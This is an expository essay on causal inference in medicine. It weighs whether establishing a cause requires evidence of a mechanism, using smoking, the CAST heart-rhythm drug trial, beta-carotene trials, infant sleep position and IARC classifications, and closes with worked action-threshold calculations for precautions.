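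Laboratory work and studies of patients can each help to establish both correlations and mechanisms. Williamson gives the example of parachutes. Nobody relies on a randomised trial to show that they save lives, and what people know about falls with and without them comes from scattered observations. But people understand the physics well enough to be confident that the observed difference in survival is genuine, so knowledge of the mechanism helps to establish the correlation.

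These distinctions make the thesis easier to satisfy, and perhaps too easy. If any good enough study of patients can satisfy both halves at once, people who rely on such studies alone have little reason to object to the thesis or to change what they do.

### The case against requiring a mechanism

Evidence-based medicine ranks evidence by how researchers obtained it, and usually places evidence about mechanisms at or near the bottom. The 2011 ranking from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts "mechanism-based reasoning" on the lowest of five levels. A training pyramid from a New York medical school puts animal and test-tube research below expert opinion. This evidence ranks low because doctors have often been confident of how a treatment would work, only for trials to show that it was useless or killed people.

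Clarke and colleagues answer that trials are fallible too. Chance can leave more of the sicker patients in one group, and patients who guess which treatment they are getting may respond differently because of it. They propose that reviewers judge the quality of evidence from both trials and mechanisms and consider the two together, without ranking mechanisms above trials.

A treatment for newborn babies shows the harm the ranking can do. Some babies' lungs are too immature to put enough oxygen into the blood, and a machine can do this outside the body. Early observations suggested that the machine raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors knew in detail how it worked. Researchers still ran a randomised trial, and then at least five more, in which some of the babies who did not get the machine died. Williamson agrees with the philosopher John Worrall, who thinks the trials were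 unnecessary. That judgement depends on how good the early comparison was. The observations alone could not rule out that other improvements in care contributed to the higher survival. It is hard to believe that those improvements explain such a large difference, mainly because we understand how the machine works.

Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, opposes any requirement to identify a mechanism. He describes two attitudes he finds in epidemiologists' writings, though he doubts anyone holds either in pure form. On the "mechanistic stance", identifying the mechanism is necessary and sufficient for inferring a cause. On the "black box stance", epidemiologists can and should infer causes from their own evidence without worrying about mechanisms.

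Broadbent presents the case for the mechanistic stance. If smokers as a group get more lung cancer, something must be happening inside individual smokers, and a causal claim looks doubtful if a long search finds no such thing. But he thinks the stance is bad methodology. He accepts that "smoking causes lung cancer" means, roughly, that some mechanism leads from smoking to lung cancer. People can still have good reason to believe the claim before they identify the mechanism, just as a householder can be sure there is a leak before finding the pipe.

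Identifying a possible mechanism is not enough to establish a cause. The Whitehall studies found that lower-ranking British civil servants had worse health than their superiors, although all of them had adequate food and shelter. Michael Marmot, who led the research, looked for ways low status could damage the body. As Broadbent points out, showing that stress can make people ill is different from showing that stress made these civil servants ill.

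Fiorentino and Dammann wrote *Evidence, Illness, and Causation* as epidemiologists, who cannot watch a disease develop inside a person and so study exposures and outcomes, leaving most of what lies between to laboratory scientists. They think a correlation and a mechanism together are often enough to support a causal claim, but they deny that both are necessary. They also note that much of the evidence for mechanisms consists of associations between smaller things, such as the dose of a drug and the level of a protein. This weakens the claim that mechanisms protect against confounding. Laboratory scientists can usually control conditions better than epidemiologists can, but when they have only observed an association, a hidden third factor may explain it too.

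Howick takes a position between Russo and Williamson and the strictest supporters of evidence-based medicine, and he uses Russo and Williamson's own historical examples against them. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis compared the death rates of mothers in Vienna and concluded that doctors could prevent childbed fever by disinfecting their hands. Russo and Williamson observe that his colleagues rejected this, arguably because no germ theory yet existed to explain it. Howick replies that many mothers and babies would have lived if the colleagues had not waited for an explanation. He also thinks life expectancy in many countries would have risen decades earlier if governments had acted against smoking before anyone knew the mechanism.

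He also cites several treatments that doctors accepted without knowing how they worked. People took aspirin for a century before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. Surgeons use electrodes deep in the brain to suppress the tremors of advanced Parkinson's disease, though researchers are still not certain how this works. Williamson questions whether comparative studies alone established such treatments. He argues that doctors believed in aspirin and anaesthesia before anyone tested them systematically, and that everyone had some background knowledge. His answer is reasonable, but it concedes part of the point, because "some background knowledge" is much less than a mechanism.

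Howick also thinks a mechanism can occasionally be enough. A large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, so anyone who understands breathing can conclude that it will help these patients breathe. Howick wonders whether the trial that later confirmed this was ethical. Few mechanisms in medicine meet both of his conditions for relying on such reasoning. Researchers must know all the relevant steps and how each behaves when a doctor intervenes, and they must allow for the body's complexity and for chance.

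Howick's examples could support a weaker rule than Russo and Williamson's, that investigators need good evidence of a correlation or of a mechanism, but not necessarily both. A correlation is enough to predict an effect, but supporters of this rule can still value mechanisms for explaining it. The goitre is an imperfect example because clinical studies had already shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and rarely harms people, so mechanics supplied only the last step of the argument. Having both kinds of evidence doesn't guarantee the truth either. Observational studies and a detailed mechanism both suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, but a randomised trial in 2002 suggested otherwise.

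### Smoking as a test case

Smoking tests the thesis better than aspirin does, because the statistical evidence was very strong at a time when the biological evidence was patchy.

When the Surgeon General's committee reported in 1964, researchers had applied tobacco tar to the lungs or airways of animals in ten studies, with negative or unclear results. Human autopsies gave better evidence. Pathologists found abnormal cells in the airways, and found more of them in people who had smoked more.

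The autopsies showed an intermediate step between the smoke and the tumour, but not which substance changed the cells, how it did so, or why only some of the changed cells became cancers. They also could not, on their own, rule out Ronald Fisher's theory that an inherited constitution made people both smoke and develop lung cancer, since that constitution might have produced the abnormal cells too.

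In 1996 researchers reported that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in smoke, damages the p53 gene at specific sites once the body has processed it, and that lung tumours often have mutations at those same sites. The p53 gene normally helps to stop damaged cells from multiplying. This evidence linking a chemical in smoke to a specific fault in tumours came 32 years after the committee's verdict and 46 years after Doll and Hill's first study.

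It is very hard to believe that nobody had established smoking as a cause of lung cancer in 1964, or perhaps until the 1990s, but this follows if investigators must know the details of a mechanism. By 1964 the case-control and cohort studies agreed, and any hidden factor would have had to be more than ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the link. Doctors were already using the claim as evidence for other claims, such as that patients who stopped smoking would live longer, and this is Williamson's own test of whether a claim is established.

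The philosopher Donald Gillies had worked with Clarke and colleagues on their defence of the thesis, in which they count smoking as a case in its favour. In 2019 he argued that smoking counts against the strong version. He considered the evidence available in 1976, when Doll and Peto published their twenty-year results on British doctors. He thought they were justified in saying that smoking causes lung cancer, although the mechanism was only plausible, not confirmed. Everyone knew that smoke contains many chemicals, that some would reach a regular smoker's lungs, and that some chemicals cause cancer. Gillies concluded that investigators need to establish the correlation but need only a plausible mechanism.

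People can make up a plausible-sounding mechanism for almost anything, and Phillips and Goodman complained that researchers do. Gillies anticipates this problem by defining a plausible mechanism as one that general background knowledge confirms, even if nobody has tested it in the particular case. The definition excludes prayers that affect past events but includes chemicals that reach the lungs.

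Gillies's rule has more trouble with Percivall Pott's finding that soot caused cancer in chimney sweeps. Nobody in the eighteenth century knew that chemicals could cause cancer, so little in the background knowledge could have confirmed the link. Yet Pott was right, and the association was very strong. A defender of Gillies could say that soot lodged in the skin was a plausible irritant, but if that is enough, the requirement excludes very little. The rule describes the smoking case well, but that does not show that a plausible mechanism is always necessary.

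Williamson keeps the strong thesis, and his general account of what clinical studies can show suggests how a defender might fit smoking into it. Russo and Williamson require only that some mechanism exists, and Williamson holds that studies of patients can show this by ruling out other explanations. Suppose there are enough independent studies of sufficient quality, enough of them agree, and the association is large. Suppose also that investigators can rule out bias, confounding, chance, unrelated trends and overlaps in meaning, and know nothing else that suggests there is no mechanism. Then either the exposure causes the disease or the disease causes the exposure, and some mechanism must connect them. If the exposure came first, it is the cause.

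The evidence of 1964 fits this pattern quite well, since the studies agreed, the association was large and the smoking came before the disease. The ten disappointing animal studies could have counted as weak evidence against a mechanism, since animals and people often respond differently, but the autopsies suggested there was one.

Yet Howick had already raised a difficulty with this reply in correspondence with Williamson before his 2011 article. He could not see how a trial provides evidence of a mechanism unless one assumes that every effect has one. In Williamson's scheme, investigators conclude that a mechanism exists because they have eliminated every explanation except causation. By then they already have their causal conclusion and are inferring the mechanism from it, so requiring a mechanism has not helped them reach that conclusion.

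Williamson can answer that the requirement still has some effect, since one of his conditions is that nothing else known counts against a mechanism. This condition blocks the inference in the prayer trial. It is a sensible check, but it is much weaker than the thesis seems to be, because someone can meet it without any idea what the mechanism is. Williamson also admits that the conditions for reasoning by elimination are rarely met in practice. He found such cases very hard to find among IARC's evaluations, and offers mists of strong acids as one possible example. For most hazards, then, he would still want independent evidence about mechanisms, such as autopsies or animal experiments.

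A more recent defence distinguishes what investigators need before they establish a causal claim from what they have afterwards. It starts from another of Russo and Williamson's arguments, that a causal claim in medicine is supposed to explain something, and that explaining an illness means pointing to a mechanism that really exists. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer therefore implies that a mechanism exists, and anyone who establishes the claim has also established that there is one. If a merely plausible mechanism were enough afterwards as well as beforehand, someone could establish the cause and still be unsure whether anything connected it to the disease, which makes no sense on this view of explanation.

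The proposed solution is to accept Gillies's version as an account of how investigators establish a cause, and Russo and Williamson's as an account of what follows once they have. In 1964 the committee needed only a plausible mechanism to reach its verdict. Once it had reached that verdict, it also knew that a real mechanism existed, although it could not describe the mechanism. Ordinary reasoning often works this way. Someone who has seen many emeralds, all green, may come to know that all emeralds are green, and then knows the colour of the next one without having seen it.

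The solution is consistent and explains why both sides seem partly right, but only by giving up the distinctive advice that the strong thesis offered investigators. If knowledge of the mechanism comes only with the verdict, it cannot help anyone reach the verdict or rule out Fisher's gene. People who must decide about a new hazard get guidance only from the weaker half, and they can follow it while treating the rest as a point about the meaning of "cause".

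The committee's behaviour gives the thesis some support, since it accepted a causal link only for cancers where it had evidence from human tissue. But those cancers also had the strongest associations, so its verdicts don't show how much the tissue evidence mattered. If that evidence was decisive, relying on it helped cause the committee's two mistakes, about bladder and oesophageal cancer.

### Believing without a mechanism, and acting without one

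Russo and Williamson's thesis concerns when a causal claim counts as established, not when people may act on it. Williamson distinguishes establishing a claim from acting on it as a precaution, and says it may be right to act first if the action requires little or if failing to act would do serious harm. In 1964, someone who held the strictest version of the thesis and thought that nobody had established the cause of lung cancer could still consistently have supported warnings on cigarette packets.

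The thesis therefore offers little support for the mechanism demand, the position that nobody should act on a risk until someone specifies how the harm would come about. This demand goes beyond Russo and Williamson by requiring the details of a mechanism, when they require only that one exists, and by applying to action a standard that they apply to belief.

Hill's view that different measures need different amounts of evidence seems close to how sensible people behave, since a leaflet costs far less than a ban. Some defenders of the early smoking verdict would partly disagree. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians recommended public education and restrictions on smoking in public places. One can argue that these measures would have been out of place unless smoking was an established cause of disease, because mistaken advice wastes money and damages public trust in doctors. The recommendations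 show that the College's members took the evidence very seriously, but not that they had met a philosopher's standard for establishing a cause.

Supporters of the black box stance are the most willing to act without knowing a mechanism. Broadbent, quoted by Fiorentino and Dammann, says that for public health, uncovering mechanisms "may well prove to be a waste of time and money". Handwashing and giving up smoking support this view, since both prevent disease whether or not anyone understands how. But both let people avoid the whole exposure without too much hardship. Where people cannot give up the exposure, they have to learn at least enough of the mechanism to know which part of the exposure does the damage.

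Howick argues that a strong comparison between groups can justify action even when accepted biology seems to contradict it, so Semmelweis's colleagues should have washed their hands. He also thinks a complete and well-tested mechanism can justify a treatment before anyone has run a trial of it. If one good kind of evidence is also enough for hazards, regulators could act on a poison before it had hurt anybody, as they can with benzo[a]pyrene's chemical relatives if they know that these follow the same steps in the body. The mechanism would have to be about as complete and well tested as Howick requires for treatments, because regulators would have no record of victims to help them correct a mistake in it.

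That leaves hazards for which there is neither a strong correlation nor a well-tested mechanism. Russo and Williamson, Gillies, Broadbent and Howick would agree that nobody has established that such a hazard causes harm. Their rules aren't enough to decide whether to take precautions against it, because that also depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what downsides the precautions would have.

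## How far to trust a proposed mechanism

Doctors have often relied on mechanisms that fall well short of Howick's conditions. In *The EBM+ movement*, Wilde (2023) gives the example of glue ear, in which sticky fluid builds up behind the eardrum. Surgeons insert a tiny tube called a grommet to equalise the pressure and let the fluid drain. According to Wilde, the current view is that grommets do not benefit these patients, even though it is easy to see why they ought to help.

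Wilde identifies two weaknesses in explanations of how a treatment works. A gripping explanation can convince people so thoroughly that they stop checking it. Explanations are also usually incomplete, since the treatment may set off other processes that cancel the expected benefit. Howick uses a chart of metabolism, which acts on every drug a patient swallows, to show how much can be missing. The chart has 49 explanatory notes, some of which mark a step as unknown. He also cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition doctors prescribe them for.

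Such examples show where reasoning from a mechanism tends to fail, but not how often, because critics collect the failures and leave out the cases where a mechanism led to the right conclusion.

### Heart-rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, many people's hearts produce extra beats that begin in the lower chambers. Patients may not feel them, but studies had found that people with more of these beats were more likely to die, even when their hearts pumped equally well. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats, and many doctors inferred that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths.

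The FDA had approved the drugs for life-threatening rhythms, and for milder ones only if the rhythms caused symptoms and the doctor thought the benefit outweighed the risk. But Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, says the drugs had become extremely popular for suppressing harmless extra beats, helped by a large marketing campaign. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

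The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the inference. Its investigators recruited 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine. The investigators then randomised only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, assigning them to that drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

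| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Died of a rhythm disturbance, or survived a cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Died of any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The relative risk of death was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). For every 22 patients treated, about one died who would have lived on a placebo.

The investigators randomised only patients in whom they had already seen the drug suppress extra beats, so the first step in the proposed mechanism held. But fewer extra beats did not lead to fewer deaths. Nobody had tested that second step before, because the pilot study had only about 500 patients and was not designed to detect differences in safety.

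Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The Heart Rhythm Society's summary, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, divides these deaths by cause. Rhythm disturbances killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5, mostly through shock after another heart attack. Second heart attacks were no more common on the drugs, which suggests that the drugs made them more dangerous. Fainting and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were also no more common, so doctors watching for warning signs would have had little to notice.

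The investigators stopped both drugs in 1989, and the FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors not to use them for less dangerous arrhythmias. The FDA kept its approval for life-threatening rhythms because CAST had not studied patients who had them. The final report, two years later, described the mechanism behind the extra deaths as unknown. The investigators and the FDA had trusted a comparison of deaths over a persuasive mechanism before anyone had another mechanism to put in its place.

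Moricizine had shown no significant excess of deaths by 1989, and the investigators kept testing it. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account of the research, reports that they stopped this trial early as well, because too many patients had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and there was little chance of a long-term benefit. The theory itself becomes doubtful when three drugs that suppress extra beats all fail to save lives. Maloney also points out that beta blockers, a different class of drug, did improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. The beats may be mostly a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death.

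Howick repeats an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. CAST gives that estimate only limited support. If all 200,000 Americans on encainide and flecainide had faced the same extra risk as the trial's patients, about 9,000 more of them would have died over ten months. Roughly 47,000 Americans died in action in Vietnam. Many of the 200,000 also had healthier hearts than the trial's patients. The estimate could be right only if it covers many more patients or other drugs.

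### Beta-carotene and lung cancer

Doctors had no evidence that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives, but researchers who hoped that beta-carotene would prevent lung cancer had both a proposed mechanism and a correlation. Beta-carotene, found in carrots and other vegetables, is an antioxidant, so it may stop cancer-causing chemicals from damaging DNA. The body also converts it to vitamin A, which helps cells mature, restraining their growth, and had prevented cancers in animals exposed to chemicals like those in cigarette smoke. People who ate more beta-carotene, or had more of it in their blood, also got less lung cancer.

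Researchers in Finland randomly assigned 29,133 male smokers aged 50 to 69 to take vitamin E, beta-carotene, both or a placebo every day for five to eight years. *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reported 876 new lung cancers. Vitamin E made no clear difference. Men who took beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancers (95% confidence interval 3% to 36%) and 8% more deaths than men who did not.

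In CARET, an American trial, people at high risk of lung cancer were already taking beta-carotene with vitamin A. The US National Cancer Institute's *Beta Carotene and Vitamin A Halted in Lung Cancer Prevention Trial* (1996) explains why the investigators told participants to stop taking the pills 21 months early, and compares the results with those of a third trial.

| Trial | Participants | Beta-carotene | Result |
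|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish trial (ATBC) | 29,133 male smokers | 20 mg a day | 18% more lung cancer, 8% more deaths |
| CARET | 18,314 smokers, former smokers and men exposed to asbestos | 30 mg a day, with vitamin A | 28% more lung cancer, 17% more deaths |
| Physicians' Health Study | 22,071 male US doctors, 11% of them smokers | 50 mg every other day | No significant effect on cancer or heart disease |

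CARET's figures were not statistically significant when the investigators stopped the trial, and it could not separate the effect of beta-carotene from that of vitamin A. The investigators stopped it because the pills showed no sign of working and the figures resembled the Finnish ones. A later analysis, *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET*, confirmed that the supplements had increased both new cases of lung cancer and deaths from it. It also found a larger excess among the heaviest drinkers. That might be a clue to the mechanism, but the researchers had examined several subgroups, so the difference could be due to chance.

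Beta-carotene pills did harm in both the Finnish trial and CARET, but the participants who started with the most beta-carotene in their blood later got less lung cancer. So the association observed in earlier studies was real. The National Cancer Institute suggested that some other compound in the same foods might be protective. People who eat plenty of vegetables may also differ from others in ways that matter more than any compound.

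As with hormone replacement therapy, a correlation and a plausible mechanism both wrongly suggested a benefit. Defenders of the Russo-Williamson thesis could reply that researchers had established neither, because nobody had ruled out confounding or observed a supplement protecting a smoker's lungs. They would be right, but this was much easier to see after the trials. Without randomisation, the harm might have stayed hidden. An 18% increase has an E-value of only about 1.6, so an ordinary confounder could have produced or concealed it.

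### Babies sleeping on their fronts

In 1944 a New York pathologist, Abramson, noted that two-thirds of the babies thought to have died of suffocation had been lying face down, although babies did not usually sleep that way. Reports from Britain and Australia supported his finding, and a short campaign advised parents against putting babies to sleep on their fronts. By the late 1950s, advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts was increasingly common.

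*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traces advice on sleeping position through 83 books and pamphlets on infant care. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in the 1955 edition of his *Baby and Child Care*, and on their fronts in the 1956 edition. By 1958 he was arguing that a baby on his back is more likely to choke on vomit, and may flatten one side of his head by always turning it the same way. Other writers claimed that lying on the front reduced wind or made breathing easier. A substantial share of the books recommended front sleeping until 1988. Gilbert and colleagues describe this advice as extrapolation from untested theory.

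They also collected 40 studies that compared the sleeping positions of babies who had died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), a sudden, unexplained death, with those of healthy babies. They added the studies one at a time in order of publication to find out when the evidence against front sleeping became statistically significant. It did so in 1970, with only two studies, when the pooled odds ratio for sleeping on the front, compared with the back, was 2.93 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47).

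Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review of the evidence from 1970 onwards might have saved more than 10,000 babies in the UK, and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia. Both figures assume that doctors would have believed the review and that parents would have followed the new advice. A careful reader in 1970 could have had doubts. The lower end of the confidence interval was close to 1, and a fairly weak confounder could account for a ratio of that size. In the older study, a coroner recorded the position in which each dead baby was found, while health visitors recorded how the healthy babies slept, and this difference could have distorted the comparison. But no studies of deaths supported the theory that favoured front sleeping.

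The advice also made front sleeping look safer than it was. Studies from before the advice changed gave a pooled odds ratio of 2.95 for front sleeping, and later ones gave 6.91. Gilbert and colleagues think that families who follow health advice tend to have babies at low risk anyway. While doctors recommended front sleeping, these families followed the advice, which lowered the first ratio. After the advice changed, they stopped, and the babies still sleeping on their fronts came more often from high-risk families. The second ratio may therefore be too high.

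The reversal rested on comparisons of this kind, since Gilbert and colleagues found no randomised trials. There was also no agreed account of how lying face down kills a baby. *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention*, a review of guidelines, reports adjusted odds ratios from 2.3 to 13.1 in more recent studies in Europe and the United States. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) links the advice to put babies on their backs with a sharp fall in sleep-related deaths in the United States in the late 1990s.

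### How the cancer agency uses mechanisms

IARC, the cancer agency that evaluated benzo[a]pyrene and DEHP, has used evidence about mechanisms both to raise and to lower its classifications. Ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, caused tumours in rats and mice. IARC judged the evidence from exposed workers to be only "limited", meaning that a causal link is credible but chance, bias or confounding might explain the findings. The gas would normally have stayed in the agency's second-highest group, "probably carcinogenic to humans", but IARC moved it to the highest group because researchers knew how it acts. It reacts directly with DNA, and workers with more exposure had more chromosome damage in their blood cells, so researchers had observed an intermediate step of the mechanism in the people at risk.

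Evidence about a mechanism led IARC to lower its cancer rating for the sweetener saccharin. IARC had listed it as possibly carcinogenic to humans after rats fed large amounts of sodium saccharin developed bladder tumours. Researchers later found that this diet causes solid particles to form in a rat's urine. The particles injure the lining of the bladder, and the cells there multiply to repair it. This does not happen in people because human urine has a different composition. IARC moved saccharin to the group for substances it cannot classify, which does not mean they are safe.

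Clarke and colleagues describe IARC's 2006 rules as a grid, with animal evidence along one side and human evidence along the other, and note that both kinds of evidence came mainly from statistical studies. Knowledge of a mechanism could then raise or lower a substance's classification. Under IARC's 2019 rules, reviewers treat mechanisms as a third body of evidence, which they grade as strong, limited or inadequate. They look for ten properties that known carcinogens often have, such as damaging DNA, causing chronic inflammation or suppressing the immune system.

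A substance can enter the highest group even when studies of cancer in people are inconclusive or missing, if there is strong evidence of these properties in exposed people and sufficient evidence of cancer in animals. Strong evidence about a mechanism alone usually places a substance no higher than "possibly carcinogenic". Reviewers can also disregard an animal tumour if there is strong evidence that it arises through a mechanism that does not operate in people.

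Reviewers who use the list of properties depend less on a persuasive story, because they look for specific measurements and do not have to connect them into a complete causal chain. But harmless things can share some of the properties. Hard exercise, for example, produces oxidative stress, which is on the list, so there is good reason not to let such evidence settle a verdict alone. IARC also judges only whether something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes at the doses people encounter.

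### Questions to ask of a mechanism

One way to judge a proposed mechanism is to ask which of its steps somebody has observed, and in whom. In CAST, researchers had seen the drugs suppress extra heartbeats in the patients themselves, but nobody had seen this save a life. Spock's readers had even less evidence, since he gave no count of babies who choked while lying on their backs. If a mechanism has five independent steps, each 90% likely to work as described, the whole chain has only about a 59% chance of working. People tend to overrate such a chain because every step sounds convincing. A study that compares deaths tests all the steps at once, so nobody has to multiply their separate probabilities.

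Even when a mechanism is real, a treatment based on it can fail if its other effects cancel the benefit. Suppose that suppressing extra beats does prevent half of all deaths in patients like those in CAST. The death rate would then have fallen from 3.0% to 1.5%. Since 7.7% of the treated patients died, the drugs would have had to kill about six in every hundred by some other route. Reasoning from mechanisms is risky in prevention because a drug can save only the patients who would otherwise have died, three in every hundred here, but it can harm anyone who takes it.

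Another question is whether the mechanism operates in people at the doses they receive. The effect seen in rats given heavy doses of saccharin does not occur in people. Beta-carotene shows that the answer can depend on which people take it. The doctors in the Physicians' Health Study took an average of 25 mg a day, which is between the doses in the two trials that found harm, so dose does not explain why the study found none. Smoking may explain it, but the study had only about 2,400 smokers, too few to rule out an 18% increase in lung cancer among them.

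### When someone says that no mechanism is possible

People also use mechanisms to dismiss a hazard, and the same questions apply. The 1940s campaign against front sleeping ended partly because of experiments by the paediatrician Woolley. Gilbert and colleagues report that he covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. The babies also moved if something obstructed their breathing. Woolley concluded in 1945 that babies did not suffocate on their fronts. He also objected that the theory made parents feel guilty, which has no bearing on whether it was true.

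His measurements may well have been accurate, but they tested only one route to death, a lack of oxygen under bedding. Front sleeping might kill in some other way. The babies he tested also reacted normally, whereas a baby who dies might be one who does not react. If one baby in 500 had such a weakness, a test of 20 babies would have a 96% chance of including none who had it.

Showing that no mechanism exists is usually much harder than showing that one does, because it requires ruling out every route from cause to effect instead of tracing one. It can be done when the objection rests on something very general. Wilde mentions a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which patients did better on homeopathic remedies than on placebo. Manufacturers often dilute these remedies until none of the original substance is likely to remain, so any route by which they worked would contradict a great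 deal of well-tested chemistry, and a flaw in the trials is easier to believe. Clarke and colleagues accept that enough good knowledge of mechanisms can override a correlation in this way, but they warn against taking such knowledge at face value.

The verdict on saccharin falls between these cases. Researchers worked out how it caused tumours in rats and found that the necessary conditions were missing in people, which is more than failing to imagine how it might cause cancer in people. But this ruled out only the mechanism they knew about. IARC had reasoned in much the same way in 2000 when it lowered its rating for the plastic softener DEHP, and it raised the rating again after researchers found other mechanisms.

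## Setting the level of evidence needed to act

The cancer agency IARC changed its rating for DEHP twice, and a regulator who waited for a verdict that could never change would never act. Under Hill's graded standards, a regulator can act on less evidence when a mistaken precaution would do little damage. Hill would replace a suspect industrial oil on weaker evidence than he would need to change the fuel people burn at home.

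The only reason Hill gave for restricting a morning-sickness drug on slight evidence was that the women and the industry would survive if he was wrong. The historian Rosner (2015) thinks Hill undoubtedly also had thalidomide in mind, and so saw even a slight chance of harm as a great risk. A rule for acting has to consider both the burden of the measure and the size of the danger.

Phillips and Goodman complain that people cite the lecture almost entirely for the nine viewpoints and overlook its last page and a half, where Hill discussed action. They suspect that his offhand dismissal of what pregnant women might want helped readers ignore this discussion, and they think public health still neglects it. One of their examples is the decongestant phenylpropanolamine, which they believe regulators banned on weak evidence without considering what consumers lost.

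### The action threshold

Suppose that a measure costs C whether or not the hazard is real, and averts harm H if it is. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, doing nothing costs pH on average, while acting costs C. The measure is worth taking when pH is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C/H

The action threshold is C/H, the cost of acting divided by the harm that acting would avert if the hazard is real. Invented figures show how Hill's gradation follows from it. If replacing the oil costs 1 unit and would avert 50 units of illness, the threshold is 2%. If banning a household fuel costs 30 units and would avert the same 50, the threshold is 60%. If the evidence puts the probability of each hazard at 20%, a regulator can consistently replace the oil and not ban the fuel.

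In this formula, knowing the mechanism matters only through its effect on p, C and H. H is the harm the measure would avert, which may be less than the hazard's total harm. So a filter that removes half of the solvent vapour in the factory has twice the threshold of an equally expensive filter that removes all of it.

Doctors face the same problem with a patient who may or may not have a disease. Pauker and Kassirer worked out a solution in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, present it, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

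1 / (1 + benefit/harm)

Here "benefit" is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment, and "harm" is what a patient without the disease loses from it. This is the same rule in other terms, because for a public hazard the benefit is H − C and the harm is C, which reduces the expression to C/H.

Doctors have not used the model much, because its thresholds often look implausibly different from the ones they apply in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues think one reason is that the original model left out what patients themselves value. They consider people who have had a dangerous blood clot and must decide whether to keep taking drugs that prevent another but can cause bleeding. Suppose that over five years the drugs cause serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevent 80% of new clots. A patient who minds a bleed and a clot equally should take the drugs if the risk of another clot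 is above 2.5%, which is 2% divided by 0.8. A patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot should take them only if the risk is above 5%. Many guidelines call a five-year risk of 3% low, yet at that risk the first patient should accept the drugs and the second should refuse them, even though they agree about the evidence.

The people who would pay for precautions against a public hazard are often not the people at risk. In the solvent factory, the managers would pay for a substitute, while the workers would get the lung disease. Managers who counted only their own losses would require far too much evidence before acting.

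### Acting while a study is under way

The simple rule treats the decision as final, but most precautions last for years and people learn more in the meantime. Suppose the factory will close in ten years and the investigators put the chance that the solvent is harmful at 10%. If it is harmful, it does 10 units of harm a year. A safe substitute costs an extra 0.5 units a year, so the threshold is 5%. After one year, a study will show whether the solvent is harmful.

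If the managers commit to the substitute for all ten years, they give up 5 units. They have a 10% chance of averting 100 units of harm, which is worth 10 units on average, so the average net gain is 5 units.

If they wait for the study, they lose nothing in the nine cases out of ten in which it clears the solvent. In the tenth case, they switch for the remaining nine years and gain 9.5 units a year, or 85.5 in all. The average gain is 8.55 units.

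If they switch at once and switch back if the study shows the solvent is safe, they get the same 8.55 from the later years. They also avert an average of 1 unit of harm in the first year, at a cost of 0.5, so the average gain is 9.05.

Waiting is better here than a ten-year commitment, even though the probability is twice the threshold, because the managers would probably go on paying for nine years to avoid a harmless solvent. Acting at once is the best option only because they can stop paying if the solvent turns out to be harmless.

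The answer changes if switching back is expensive. Suppose it costs 2 units. The managers would have to switch back nine times in ten, so acting at once would lose an average of 1.8 units and become worse than waiting. The two plans break even when switching back costs about 0.56 units, only slightly more than one year's bill for the substitute. If the managers cannot switch back at all, perhaps because they have to rebuild the plant, they should act before the study reports only if the probability is above about 34%, nearly seven times the simple threshold.

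Harm can be irreversible too. Suppose the first year of exposure to the solvent does all the damage, so that workers exposed for a year will suffer the full 100 units whatever happens later. A study that takes a year would then finish too late to help them.

| Plan | Original example | Switching back costs 2 units | First year's exposure does all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit for ten years | 5 | 5 | 5 |
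| Wait for the study | 8.55 | 8.55 | 0 |
| Switch now, switch back if cleared | 9.05 | 7.25 | 9.05 |

The probability is 10% in every column of the table, so people who argue about whether to wait for more evidence often argue about the wrong quantity.

The example also assumes a free study that cannot be wrong. If the study missed a real hazard one time in five but never raised a false alarm, finding no hazard would cut the probability of one from 10% to about 2%. That is still below the threshold, so the managers would be right to switch back, but the average gain from switching at once would fall from 9.05 to 7.34.

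If the study costs 1 unit, it is worth doing only in the middle range of probabilities.

| Probability that the solvent is harmful | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 1.2% | Keep the solvent and skip the study |
| 1.2% to 5% | Keep the solvent while the study runs |
| 5% to 78% | Switch while the study runs, and switch back if it clears the solvent |
| Above 78% | Switch for good and skip the study |

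The outer limits correspond to the two thresholds Pauker and Kassirer derived for doctors choosing whether to withhold treatment, order a test that has its own risks, or treat without testing.

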